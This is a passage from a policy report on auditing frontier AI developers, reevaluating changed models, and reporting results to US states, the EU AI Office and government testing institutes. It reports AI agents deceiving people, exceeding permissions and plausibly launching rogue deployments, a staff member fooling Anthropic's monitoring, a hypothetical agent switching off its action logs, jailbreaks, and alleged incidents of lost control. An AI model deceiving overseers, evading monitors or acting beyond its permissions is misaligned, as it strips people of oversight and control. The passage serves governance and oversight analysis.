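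Five of the 16 participants initially gave other answers. Anthropic followed up with these five but not with those whose answers implied less risk, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to correct this. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and said it would probably have disagreed with that conclusion if it had relied on that evidence alone.

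METR based its conclusions about Opus 4.6 partly on the fact that the public had used the model for weeks or months without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence for a released model, but an auditor could not use it for a model that only the developer's staff had used, as in the invented claim.

#### The Frontier Risk Report

For its May 2026 Frontier Risk Report, METR examined four companies' internal models itself instead of reviewing a document written by one of the companies. It used benchmarks, eight open-ended tasks, private incident reports, and information about how the companies monitored their agents. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation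 or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down.

Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions in order to finish, or to appear to finish. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.

The staff member who attacked Anthropic's monitoring disabled or fooled it with modest effort. But METR judged that current models would find this very hard, because the monitors would also read the models' planning. Monitors that could read the staff member's notes would have caught the attack almost immediately. An auditor who reported only the successful attack would therefore have made the monitoring look weaker against AI agents than it was.

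#### A claim just below two

METR's most extensive review of a single company so far took 11 weeks between August and October 2026. A small team examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using internal performance data, staffing and computing records, and about 15 interviews. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

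Anthropic's public report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, but that Anthropic also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's estimate, but "about two" would have been more informative. Auditors should therefore check even literally true claims against the underlying numbers and consider what readers would conclude from them.

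METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the assessment in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that Anthropic appeared to have passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Disagreement over a threshold is more serious than disagreement over wording, because a developer that crosses a threshold may have to add new protections.

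#### Access and control over the text

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it was and was not allowed to discuss. Readers can't check the conclusions themselves, but they can see roughly how much they have to take on trust.

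Other assessments relied much more on the company. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, mainly using information that Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one interview. METR also had ten business days to run a few of its own tests. Anthropic could edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

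Anthropic does not appear to have used its veto to suppress a published criticism, but when no review appears, outsiders can't tell whether a company blocked one or nobody wrote one. The Illinois audit is stronger in this respect because the developer must publish the report, with any permitted redactions, even if the auditor finds serious violations.

### Internal audit

Large companies often have internal auditors, employees who check other departments and ideally report to the board rather than to the managers they examine. At the hypothetical company, internal auditors could look at each release as it happened. They might notice the first violation in February and have the release software changed within weeks, while the outside auditor might not arrive until the following year.

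AI developers already do something similar with their safety arguments. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was published with both an internal review and an outside review by METR. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team wrote the internal review, and METR received a draft of it. Seeing the internal review gives an outside reviewer a head start, because internal reviewers know which assumptions people inside the company already doubt.

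Anthropic's August 2026 report also includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, of its misalignment assessment. A model can read a long argument quickly and may catch contradictions. But Claude's review is even harder to treat as independent than an employee's, because Anthropic trained Claude and the assessment concerns the risk that Anthropic's models are misaligned.

The main weakness of internal audit is that the company controls the auditors' jobs, budgets and access. The auditors may also share their coworkers' assumptions, which Brundage et al. cite as a reason to bring in outsiders. Even an excellent internal audit cannot show the public that nobody softened its findings.

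An outside auditor can still use the internal team's work after testing it. Suppose the internal auditors checked all 200 decisions and reported eight of the ten violations. If the outside auditor rechecked 50 of the 192 decisions the internal auditors had cleared, it would have a 55% chance of missing both remaining violations. If it found one, the internal auditors' other conclusions would also need a closer look.

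Internal auditors may also need protection if managers ignore them. The Illinois Act defines a "covered employee" as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably includes an internal auditor who checks whether dangerous-capability tests took place, but it might not include one who checks only whether managers signed the forms.

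## Evaluating again after a model changes

Developers change their models after release, and customers find new ways to use them, so a test result can go out of date while the model is still on sale. California and Illinois leave each developer to decide which changes are big enough to report. The EU's Code of Practice lists the kinds of change that call for a new assessment and also sets a six-month interval for reassessing each company's strongest models.

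### How a result goes out of date

Further training is the most obvious reason to evaluate a model again. A company that fine-tunes its model on programming problems in June can no longer rely on a hacking test from March. But a model can also become more capable without any change to its weights. A model that could only write attack code can run the code and fix its mistakes once it has a command line. If the developer lets it reason for longer, it may solve problems it used to fail. If the price of tokens halves, an attacker with a fixed budget can buy twice as many attempts.

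On UK AISI's cyber ranges, a larger token budget alone raised performance by up to 59%. UK AISI was comparing budgets, not following a model after its release, but a customer who can pay for the extra tokens could get a similar gain at any time.

Wider access raises the risk even if the model's abilities stay the same. Suppose a developer's safeguards stop all but one in 10,000 harmful requests. If a limited release attracts 1,000 such requests, probably none will get through, but if a general release attracts a million, about 100 will.

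Outsiders also get better at bringing out what a model can do. Anthropic tried to allow for this in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) by asking whether a model was likely to stay below the company's danger thresholds unless widely accessible techniques made surprising advances. It left some margin for people who might modify or steal the model, but acknowledged that these future effects were very difficult to estimate.

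### What "substantially modified" leaves to the developer

Illinois requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. California has the same rule, and New York's final law largely follows California's. Illinois does not define "substantially modified," but a large developer must describe in its framework how it decides whether a model has changed enough to need a new report.

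In *California SB 53*, the law firm Nelson Mullins advises developers to write their own definition of a substantial modification and suggests fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and structural changes as examples. All three alter the model itself, so a developer that adopted this list could add a tool or lengthen the model's reasoning without triggering a report. The developer could instead define a substantial modification by results, for example as any change that raises a dangerous-capability score by ten points. That definition would cover a new tool that raised the score that much, but the developer would have to run the test to find out whether it applied.

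Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but do not have to write a framework, so outsiders may never learn which changes these developers count as substantial.

Even a change that meets the definition requires only a disclosure, not a new test. A large developer must summarize the risk assessments it carried out under its framework. If the framework does not call for new tests, the company could arguably summarize the old ones. The duty applies only when the company makes the model available to outsiders. A modified model that only its staff use needs no transparency report, although its risks may appear in the confidential summaries that the state receives.

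Anthropic had recommended that developers update their disclosures when models are "substantially modified", and argued that transparency standards should be flexible and lightweight. Flexible wording will probably stay usable for longer than a numerical threshold, but it limits what an auditor can find. The Illinois auditor can report that a company ignored its own definition, but has little basis for reporting that the definition was poor. The National Law Review notes that California's Department of Technology must review the definitions in that state's law every year and may recommend updates. The department could use that review to suggest a definition of substantial modification, but only legislators could adopt it.

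### The Code's trigger points and six-month updates

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires each signatory to choose "trigger points" for testing throughout a model's life and justify them in its framework. The Code's examples are time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute (the computing a model uses to answer) and affordances (what the model's setup lets it do, such as use tools). At each point, the signatory runs "lighter-touch" evaluations, which can be automated. If the results are worrying, it widens the assessment or repeats the full one.

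Separately, the company must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its case for accepting the risks. The Code gives five examples:

- A condition has occurred that the company itself listed as one that would invalidate its case.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances have changed materially or will do so, for instance through further training, additional tools or more inference compute.
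- People are using the model, or building it into other systems, in materially different ways.
- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
- New evidence, such as a much better evaluation method, suggests that the earlier assessment was materially wrong.

The first of these gives the AI Office a simple check. If a company argued that its model was safe because it could not run code, and listed code execution as a condition that would invalidate the argument, it would struggle to justify giving the model a command line without updating the argument.

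A company that deliberately changes a model must finish the full assessment and the updated report before it offers the changed version on the market. If something else prompts the reassessment, such as an incident or a discovery by outsiders, the company has a "reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of the cause. It does not have to repeat parts of the earlier assessment that are still appropriate.

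The regular interval applies to models that are among the company's most capable on the market. For these, the company must give the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, with three exceptions:

- The model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed since the last report.
- The company will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model for every systemic risk.

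A fair objection to fixed intervals is that they can divert safety engineers into documenting models that have barely changed. The first exception covers models that have not changed at all, but not models that the company improves slightly every month, for which regular checks are most useful.

A company cannot avoid these duties by keeping each round of training small, because the European Commission's guidelines treat everything a provider does to a model after the start of its large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the one-third rule for modifying a model applies only to other companies, never to the original provider. A provider whose model starts below 10^25 operations must also keep tracking its compute after release, because later training could take the model above that threshold.

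### How company triggers have changed

Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic first ran a preliminary assessment to find out whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had tested comprehensively. A model qualified if it improved on automated tests in risky domains by the equivalent of four times the "Effective Compute", or if six months of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. Effective Compute expresses better performance as the amount of extra training that would have produced it. For example, if better training methods make a model as good at coding as one trained with three times the computation, its Effective Compute on coding has tripled. Anthropic called measuring Effective Compute an open research question.

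A model below both limits needed no further testing unless the executive responsible for the policy decided otherwise. When a model reached either limit, Anthropic aimed to finish the comprehensive tests and decide what to do within about a month.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective since July, calls for a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all of the company's publicly deployed models and some internal ones. Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has publicly analyzed. It also publishes one within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

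| Trigger | 2025 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Measured capability | Gain equivalent to 4x Effective Compute | "Significantly more capable", in Anthropic's judgment |
| Elapsed time | Comprehensive tests after six months of accumulated improvements | Risk Report every three to six months |
| Internal models | Same capability and time triggers | Analysis within 30 days if the risks are significantly greater |

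The schedule is now stricter in one way, because a report is due even if no model has improved. But a report can rely on existing tests, and Anthropic has replaced the fourfold figure in its timing rules with its own judgment. An outsider with the test results could have shown that Anthropic had passed the old limit and failed to act, but this is much harder now that the limit is defined by the word "significantly".

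In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI reviewed the February 2026 version of the policy, which introduced Risk Reports. It considered the reports valuable for transparency but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting. GovAI also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Still, it thought being honest about constraints was better than keeping commitments that a company would not follow in practice.

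An auditor should also check which document is binding. Anthropic describes its scaling policy as voluntary and handles legal requirements in separate documents, so the policy may not contain the definition of "substantially modified" that applies in California. OpenAI also has separate documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its framework under California law and the public summary of its European one, while OpenAI (2026) describes its older *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation for managing the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. The *Preparedness Framework* argues that more frequent releases require evaluations that can scale, which makes automated tests more important.

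### Two changes to one model

Suppose a large developer that has signed the Code trained its best model with 2 × 10^26 operations and released it in March. The model breaks into six of 20 simulated company networks, or 30%. The developer adds a safety margin of 15 points to its scores, which brings the model to 45%. The developer's next cyber tier, which calls for stronger protections, begins at 50%, so the model falls below that tier.

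In May, the company fine-tunes the model with another 2 × 10^25 operations, 10% of the original compute. The cyber score stays the same. In July, it adds an agent tool that lets the model plan an attack and run several attempts in parallel. The model now breaks into 12 of the 20 networks, which is 60%, or 75% with the margin included.

| Rule | Fine-tuning in May | Agent tool in July |
|---|---|---|
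| California and Illinois: new transparency report | Only if the framework counts 10% more compute as substantial | Not under a definition based on training; yes under one based on test results |
| Code: lighter tests | Only if the company chose a trigger this small | Only if the company chose new tools as a trigger |
| Code: full assessment before the change ships | Not if nothing relevant changed materially | Yes |
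| Code: six-month update, due in September | Yes, if the training changed the model's abilities or behavior at all | Yes, though the July update restarts the clock |
| Anthropic's 2025 triggers | No; it counts toward the six-month limit | Probably not at once; the six-month limit or the responsible executive could require tests |
| Anthropic's 2026 triggers | Covered by the next Risk Report | The same, unless Anthropic judges the result a significantly more capable model |

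The tool is the more dangerous change, but a state framework that defines modification by training would not cover it. Under the Code, the company would have to reassess its cyber risk before launching the tool, by default with an outside evaluator. Allowing 20 business days for testing would delay the launch by about a month. The company could reuse its biological results if it had good reason to think the tool didn't affect them.

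The outcome would be different if a customer built the tool. The developer would not have made a deliberate change, so it would only have to update its report within a reasonable time after learning about the tool, when people would already be using it. Whether the developer learns about the tool depends on how it monitors the model after release. The Code suggests methods such as rewarding people who report problems, running public leaderboards, and searching software repositories and known malware.

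If another company did the fine-tuning, it would not become a provider, because 10% is well below the one-third threshold. If the original model had instead taken 9.5 × 10^25 operations to train, the same 10% would have made it a frontier model under the state laws, even if its score had not changed.

### Screening tests

Running every dangerous-capability test after every update would be impractical, so developers use a short, inexpensive test to decide whether the full set is necessary. This test has to be sensitive, because a false alarm only adds some unnecessary testing, but if the test misses a real gain in capability, developers won't run the full set.

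Suppose a company screens each version with 100 questions and runs the full set of tests if the score rises by at least ten points. The old version's true success rate is 50% and the new one's is 60%. Because both scores vary by chance, the measured gain will fall below ten points about half the time, and the company will miss the improvement. A five-point threshold would catch the improvement about three times in four, but about a quarter of unchanged models would also trigger the full tests. With 1,000 questions and a five-point threshold, the company would catch the improvement about 99% of the time and raise a false alarm about 1% of the time. These figures treat the two scores as independent. For automated questions, the larger screen is usually worth running.

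Adding questions to the screen does not help if none of them test what changed. In the example above, a question set without the agent tool would have shown no gain in July. A saturated benchmark cannot show much improvement either.

The Code is weak here because its lighter tests do not have to meet the appendix's requirement for strong elicitation. A company could therefore screen a model with basic prompts while its customers use it with much better software. The Code is stricter when a company wants to treat a model as similarly safe to an older one. The benchmarks for that comparison can be lightweight, but they must be state of the art and follow the normal rules for evaluations.

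### Many small updates

A developer could improve a model substantially without triggering a new assessment. Suppose its framework requires full tests whenever an update raises the cyber score by more than five percentage points over the previous version. The developer releases eight updates that each add four points. The score rises from 20% to 52%, and the developer has followed its framework without repeating the full tests.

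Anthropic's 2025 policy avoided this problem by comparing each model with the last one tested comprehensively. If each update had raised Effective Compute by 30%, the total would have been 1.3^5 ≈ 3.7 times the baseline after five updates, and the sixth would have triggered new tests by raising it to about 4.8 times. Six months of small improvements would also have triggered them.

The 2026 policy compares a new model with every model whose risks Anthropic has publicly analyzed. A system card, the document that accompanies a release, counts as a public analysis, so each release with a system card could raise the baseline for the next one. The Risk Reports limit how long this can continue, because they must cover every public model at least every six months.

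The Code has a similar weakness. It lets a company skip outside testing of a model that is similarly safe to a reference model, and it does not clearly prevent the company from using each fully assessed version as the reference for the next. A company that did this could also claim an exception to the six-month update if the comparison held for every systemic risk. If a reference model loses its safe status, the company has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped.

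Models outside a company's top group don't need a six-month update. A cheaper model that gradually gained tools and training would need a new report only when the company recognized a material change.

An assessor can check for this kind of drift without waiting for a trigger. The developer should be able to provide a list of every version and tool it has released since the last full assessment, with the screening scores side by side. If the latest version scores far above the last fully tested version, the assessor should ask for the full tests again, even if no single update broke a rule.

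## Reporting the results to governments and the public

Most of what a developer learns from its tests stays inside the company. American state agencies receive summaries that few people are allowed to read, and the public gets summaries of what the company tested before a release. The EU's AI Office receives much more detailed documents from companies that signed the Code of Practice, but mainly about models that are going on sale.

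### What the American states receive

Suppose a large frontier developer tests an agent that only its own staff use. In six of 400 test runs, or 1.5%, the agent switches off the software that records its actions. Staff start about 2,000 sessions with the agent every day, so if it behaved the same way in ordinary work, it would do so about 30 times a day.

California's SB 53 requires the company to send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The company files it through a confidential portal described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. Summaries are due every three months, unless the company tells the office in writing that it will follow another reasonable schedule.

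SB 53 does not say how long the summary must be or what it must contain. "In rare cases the agent interfered with monitoring, and we consider the remaining risk low" would probably count, and a state official who read it would not learn about the 1.5% or the 30 sessions a day. Because the duty covers "any assessment", a company that assessed nothing in a quarter would apparently have nothing to send.

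The Illinois rule is almost identical and has no separate later start date, so it seems to begin with the rest of the Act on 1 January 2027. Developers report to the state's emergency management agency. The law firm Clark Hill's *Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act Creates New Compliance Obligations* (2026) reads the Act as requiring the agency to accept any alternative schedule, which California does not require. The Act's wording is awkward, though, and a developer could argue that the agency's agreement applies only to written updates. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) lists sending risk assessments to state officials among the duties that the three states share, so New York should receive them too.

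The test result is not a "critical safety incident", because that term excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it. If the agent switched off its records during real work, the company would have to report it only if the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. It would then have 72 hours to report in Illinois and, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), 15 days in California.

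The public would learn about the result only if the company released the agent, because it would then have to summarize its risk assessments in a transparency report. Illinois requires those summaries in a machine-readable format, which should make companies easier to compare. California's bill originally applied its public disclosure rules to internal models too, but late amendments replaced this with the confidential summaries, according to the California State Assembly analysis.

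### What the AI Office receives

Companies that signed the EU's Code must give the AI Office their Safety and Security Framework, without redactions, within five business days of approving it. The Model Report is due by the time the model goes on the market, and the company can redact it only where national security law requires. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send an interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later.

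A Model Report must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If the invented developer released its agent in Europe, five samples from the 400 runs would have about a 7% chance of including one in which the agent switched off its records. The Code also requires any transcripts that materially affect the understanding of the risk, and the AI Office can ask for more random samples.

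The Code does not require a Model Report while only the company's staff use the agent. Unlike the Code, the American states require companies to report regularly on internal models, although the summaries may contain little.

Signatories have to publish summaries of these documents only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can leave out details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

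| Document | Who receives it | When | Redactions | Who else can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report (the three states) | The public | At release | Allowed | Anyone |
| Internal-use summary (California) | Cal OES | Every three months or on the developer's schedule | Already a summary | Officials with a need to know |
| Internal-use summary (Illinois) | The emergency management agency | Every three months or on another agreed schedule | Already a summary | Officials with a need to know |
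| Audit report (Illinois) | The public, the agency and the attorney general | Within 30 days of the developer receiving it | Allowed | Anyone |
| Framework (EU Code) | AI Office | Within five business days of approval | None | The public may get a summary |
| Model Report (EU Code) | AI Office | By release, then after updates | Only under national security law | The public may get a summary |

### Who may read the confidential reports

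The Illinois Act and the California statute (as published by Counsel Stack, a legal database) allow only officials with "a specific need to know" to access reports on internal use.

Both states also exempt incident reports from public records requests. CalMatters (2025) reported that California can share them with legislators and the governor, possibly with trade secrets redacted. Illinois officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, after considering the risks to security and trade secrets. Illinois also exempts internal-use summaries, employees' reports, and any unredacted audit reports or auditors' working papers that the state holds.

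These exemptions apply to whole categories of document, so an internal-use summary that reported no danger and contained no trade secrets would still be exempt. The EU's AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, but people can request documents under the EU's general access rules. The Commission can refuse requests in order to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. A journalist would probably not get a Model Report this way, but could challenge the refusal in court.

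### The audit report in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly requires the developer to publish the redacted audit report with a high-level summary of the findings, and to send the redacted report to the agency and the attorney general. The developer decides what to redact, and may remove information when necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. The published version must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction, as far as the reason for the redaction allows.

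DLA Piper's lawyers found no explicit right for any state body to see the full report. The enacted text supports their reading, since it lets the agency and the attorney general request access to the report only "with redactions". They will already have a redacted copy, so it is unclear what this clause adds. It may let them request a version with only the redactions the law permits, if the company seems to have removed too much.

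However, the Act exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession, which suggests that legislators expected the state to hold one occasionally. A developer might volunteer one, or the attorney general might obtain one in a lawsuit. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward, so the evidence should still exist.

Excessive redaction is hard to police under these rules. Suppose the auditor writes that the developer released ten models before it finished testing them, "including its most capable one," and the developer blacks out the quoted phrase as a trade secret. A developer that fails to publish a "compliant document" faces a fine, and a report with unnecessary redactions is arguably not compliant. But the attorney general would have to suspect that the redaction was improper before seeing the hidden text. The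 auditor knows what the text says, but the Act does not require the auditor to tell the state, and the developer can impose confidentiality requirements on the auditor.

### Frank reports and public scrutiny

The best argument for confidentiality is that companies write more openly when they do not expect their words to appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. If the invented developer had to publish its quarterly summary, its lawyers would want to remove the 1.5% figure. The developer might also run fewer assessments, since it has to report only those it carries out. Some details are also dangerous to publish, because an account of which questions get past a model's biological safeguards would help others bypass them.

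The American laws weaken this argument because they keep companies' reports confidential without requiring detail. A developer that sends Cal OES two vague sentences gets the same confidentiality as one that sends its failure rates. The danger argument also does not apply to every result. Publishing the 1.5% figure would embarrass the company but would not help anyone attack it.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the agency. If four successive summaries described an agent that switched off its records more and more often, and Cal OES did nothing, nobody outside would know. Public commitments are much easier to check. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control.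 The group could make this accusation only because OpenAI's commitment was public.

Several options short of full publication would give readers more information, and the simplest is a better redaction note. Readers learn almost nothing from "We removed confidential business information." They can judge how much to worry if the note instead says, "We removed the names of two software flaws that we have not fixed, and the conclusion does not depend on them." None of the state laws requires a company to disclose whether a redaction affects the conclusion. An Illinois auditor could disclose this in its own report, as METR did in part when it published a table of the evidence it could not discuss.

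An agency could also publish a log of the filings it receives, listing the company's name, the date and whether officials asked follow-up questions. If eight large developers filed every quarter, the log would have 32 entries a year and would reveal nothing about the models. Illinois is already set to publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements, so a log would be a small addition.

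California and Illinois have both chosen anonymized reports. Cal OES must publish yearly summaries of critical safety incidents from 1 January 2027, and the Illinois agency must send its first report to the legislature and the governor by 1 January 2029. Anonymity works well in American aviation, where NASA collects confidential safety reports from pilots and others, removes identifying details and publishes them in a database. But there are many thousands of pilots and only about eight large AI developers. A detailed account of an escaped AI agent would point to one or two companies, so the agencies may publish little more than counts.

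The EU's approach seems better than Illinois's because it gives the regulator the full document and the public a reduced one. Illinois could adopt this approach for audits with a short amendment, since its freedom-of-information exemption already covers unredacted reports. The agency would then need strong security, because its store of full audit reports would attract hackers and foreign governments.

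### What California has done with its reports

California's is the only one of the three state laws in force, and the state has published little about the results. Cal OES does not list the number of submissions on its portal page. Its yearly summaries will cover incidents but not necessarily the internal-use reports, so the public may never learn how many of those the office received.

The reporting rules did not cover the year's best-known failures. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not apply to the OpenAI hack and that the law's sponsor, Scott Wiener, called this a mistake. Under the statute, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. According to the Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed some categories of incident late in the process to those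 that caused harm. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reported that OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen the law.

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He alleges at least 80 undisclosed incidents in which the company lost control of its models, some involving access to personal information (Mills, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*). He sued under public nuisance and unfair competition law, not SB 53. If the allegation is right and the state found out about these incidents only by investigating, its officials learned little from the reporting system about the most important failures.

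#### Staff and budgets

The governor's 2026–27 budget proposed two positions and $618,000 a year for Cal OES to set up the channels for incident reports and internal-use summaries. The state's Department of Justice, which enforces SB 53, would get eight positions and $2.2 million in the first year. These figures come from the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026), in which staff recommended in March that senators leave both proposals open. Because the bill was amended late, legislators had no estimate of Cal OES's costs when they considered it.

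Two people could read 32 summaries a year in about a third of their time, even if each summary took one person a full week. Checking the summaries is much harder because SB 53 gives the office no express power to demand the tests behind them.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues for this kind of checking. It describes SB 53 as a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify it. It calls on California to strengthen its evaluation capacity and ensure that the state receives enough information about serious incidents. So far, California has mostly implemented the disclosure part. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the report, has since joined Cal OES, which may help with verification.

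#### Proposals to verify the reports

Newsom acted on some of these gaps on 18 September. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked officials to study whether independent verification organizations should check developers' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. It also asked them to consider broadening the definition of reportable incidents to include loss of control. The order brought forward the deadline for the state's criteria for these organizations by eight months, to 1 May 2027, so the first verifiers could start work earlier than SB 813 alone would have required.

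The resulting recommendations, announced in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), go further by calling for the state to set baseline standards, require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment, and expand incident reporting. Verification would help Cal OES more than longer summaries would. If an outside body had examined the invented agent's test records, officials would have some basis for judging whether "rare" was accurate.

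The proposals would become law only if the legislature passed them. Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that they could form the basis of a special legislative session.

### Paying for the work in Illinois

Illinois has a more flexible way to fund expert staff, because its agency sets the charge to large developers from its own yearly cost estimate and adds any shortfall from earlier years. Ten specialists at the $464,000 a year that AVERI budgeted for each of its staff would cost the agency about $4.6 million a year. If eight developers split this equally, each would pay $580,000, or at most 0.12% of a large developer's annual revenue. The agency could then afford people able to judge an audit report, though they would still be reading the redacted copy.

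## When a government does the testing itself

A government can employ examiners itself if it does not want developers to choose and pay them. Civil servants have no contract to lose, and they can work with secrets that a private firm may never see. But the British and American testing institutes rely on developers to share their models voluntarily. In September 2026, two of the most important developers were reportedly preparing to withhold new models from the British institute.

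### Testing by agreement in Britain and America

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the British government's technology department. It has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. Under voluntary agreements, developers give it models before release. Its staff test the models for cyber, chemical and biological dangers and try to break their safeguards.

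Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) drew on tests of more than 30 models. In early 2024, models completed about 10% of apprentice-level hacking tasks, and by late 2025 they completed about half. The testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they attacked, but some took much more work. Finding one for biological misuse took 10 minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. Comparisons like this require someone to test rival companies' models in the same way, which a single developer can rarely do.

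UK AISI has no legal power to demand a model, so it can lose access as suddenly as a private tester can. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported on 25 September that the institute would not get access to test new models from either company. Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST, in the Commerce Department. Its predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. On 5 May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). The agreements let it test models before and after release, and developers may supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier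 AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026) reports that officials had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to match the Commerce Secretary's directives and the White House's AI Action Plan. An interagency task force called TRAINS does the testing under CAISI's oversight. It focuses on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*.

CAISI's best-known published result concerns DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that never signed an agreement. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI did not need DeepSeek's permission because the company publishes its weights. The Commerce Secretary used the results to warn against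 relying on foreign AI, but anyone can download DeepSeek's models and check the figures. Publishing an equally harsh result about an American developer would be riskier for CAISI, because that developer could stop cooperating.

### The unpublished American framework

In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a second route for government testing, limited to cyber capabilities. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes a classified process for measuring how good a model is at cyberattack and defense. A model that scores high enough becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage, makes the final decision, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026).

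Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, as Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) explains. Thirty days is about 21 working days, roughly what the EU's Code recommends.

The order states that it does not authorize any mandatory licence or clearance before release. Officials finished the detailed framework by the 1 August deadline and briefed companies on it three days later. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only a select group of companies would know the details. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents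 and reached an agreement with the administration that month. But The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that officials later refused to produce key documents.

Some secrecy is reasonable, since a public list of hacking tests could help hackers and would let developers train their models to pass them. It is harder to justify hiding which models the framework covers and what happens after a bad result. A start-up that was not at the briefing can't tell whether officials expect to see its model. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system and asks whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction might explain UK AISI's loss of access, but outsiders cannot check without the framework's text.

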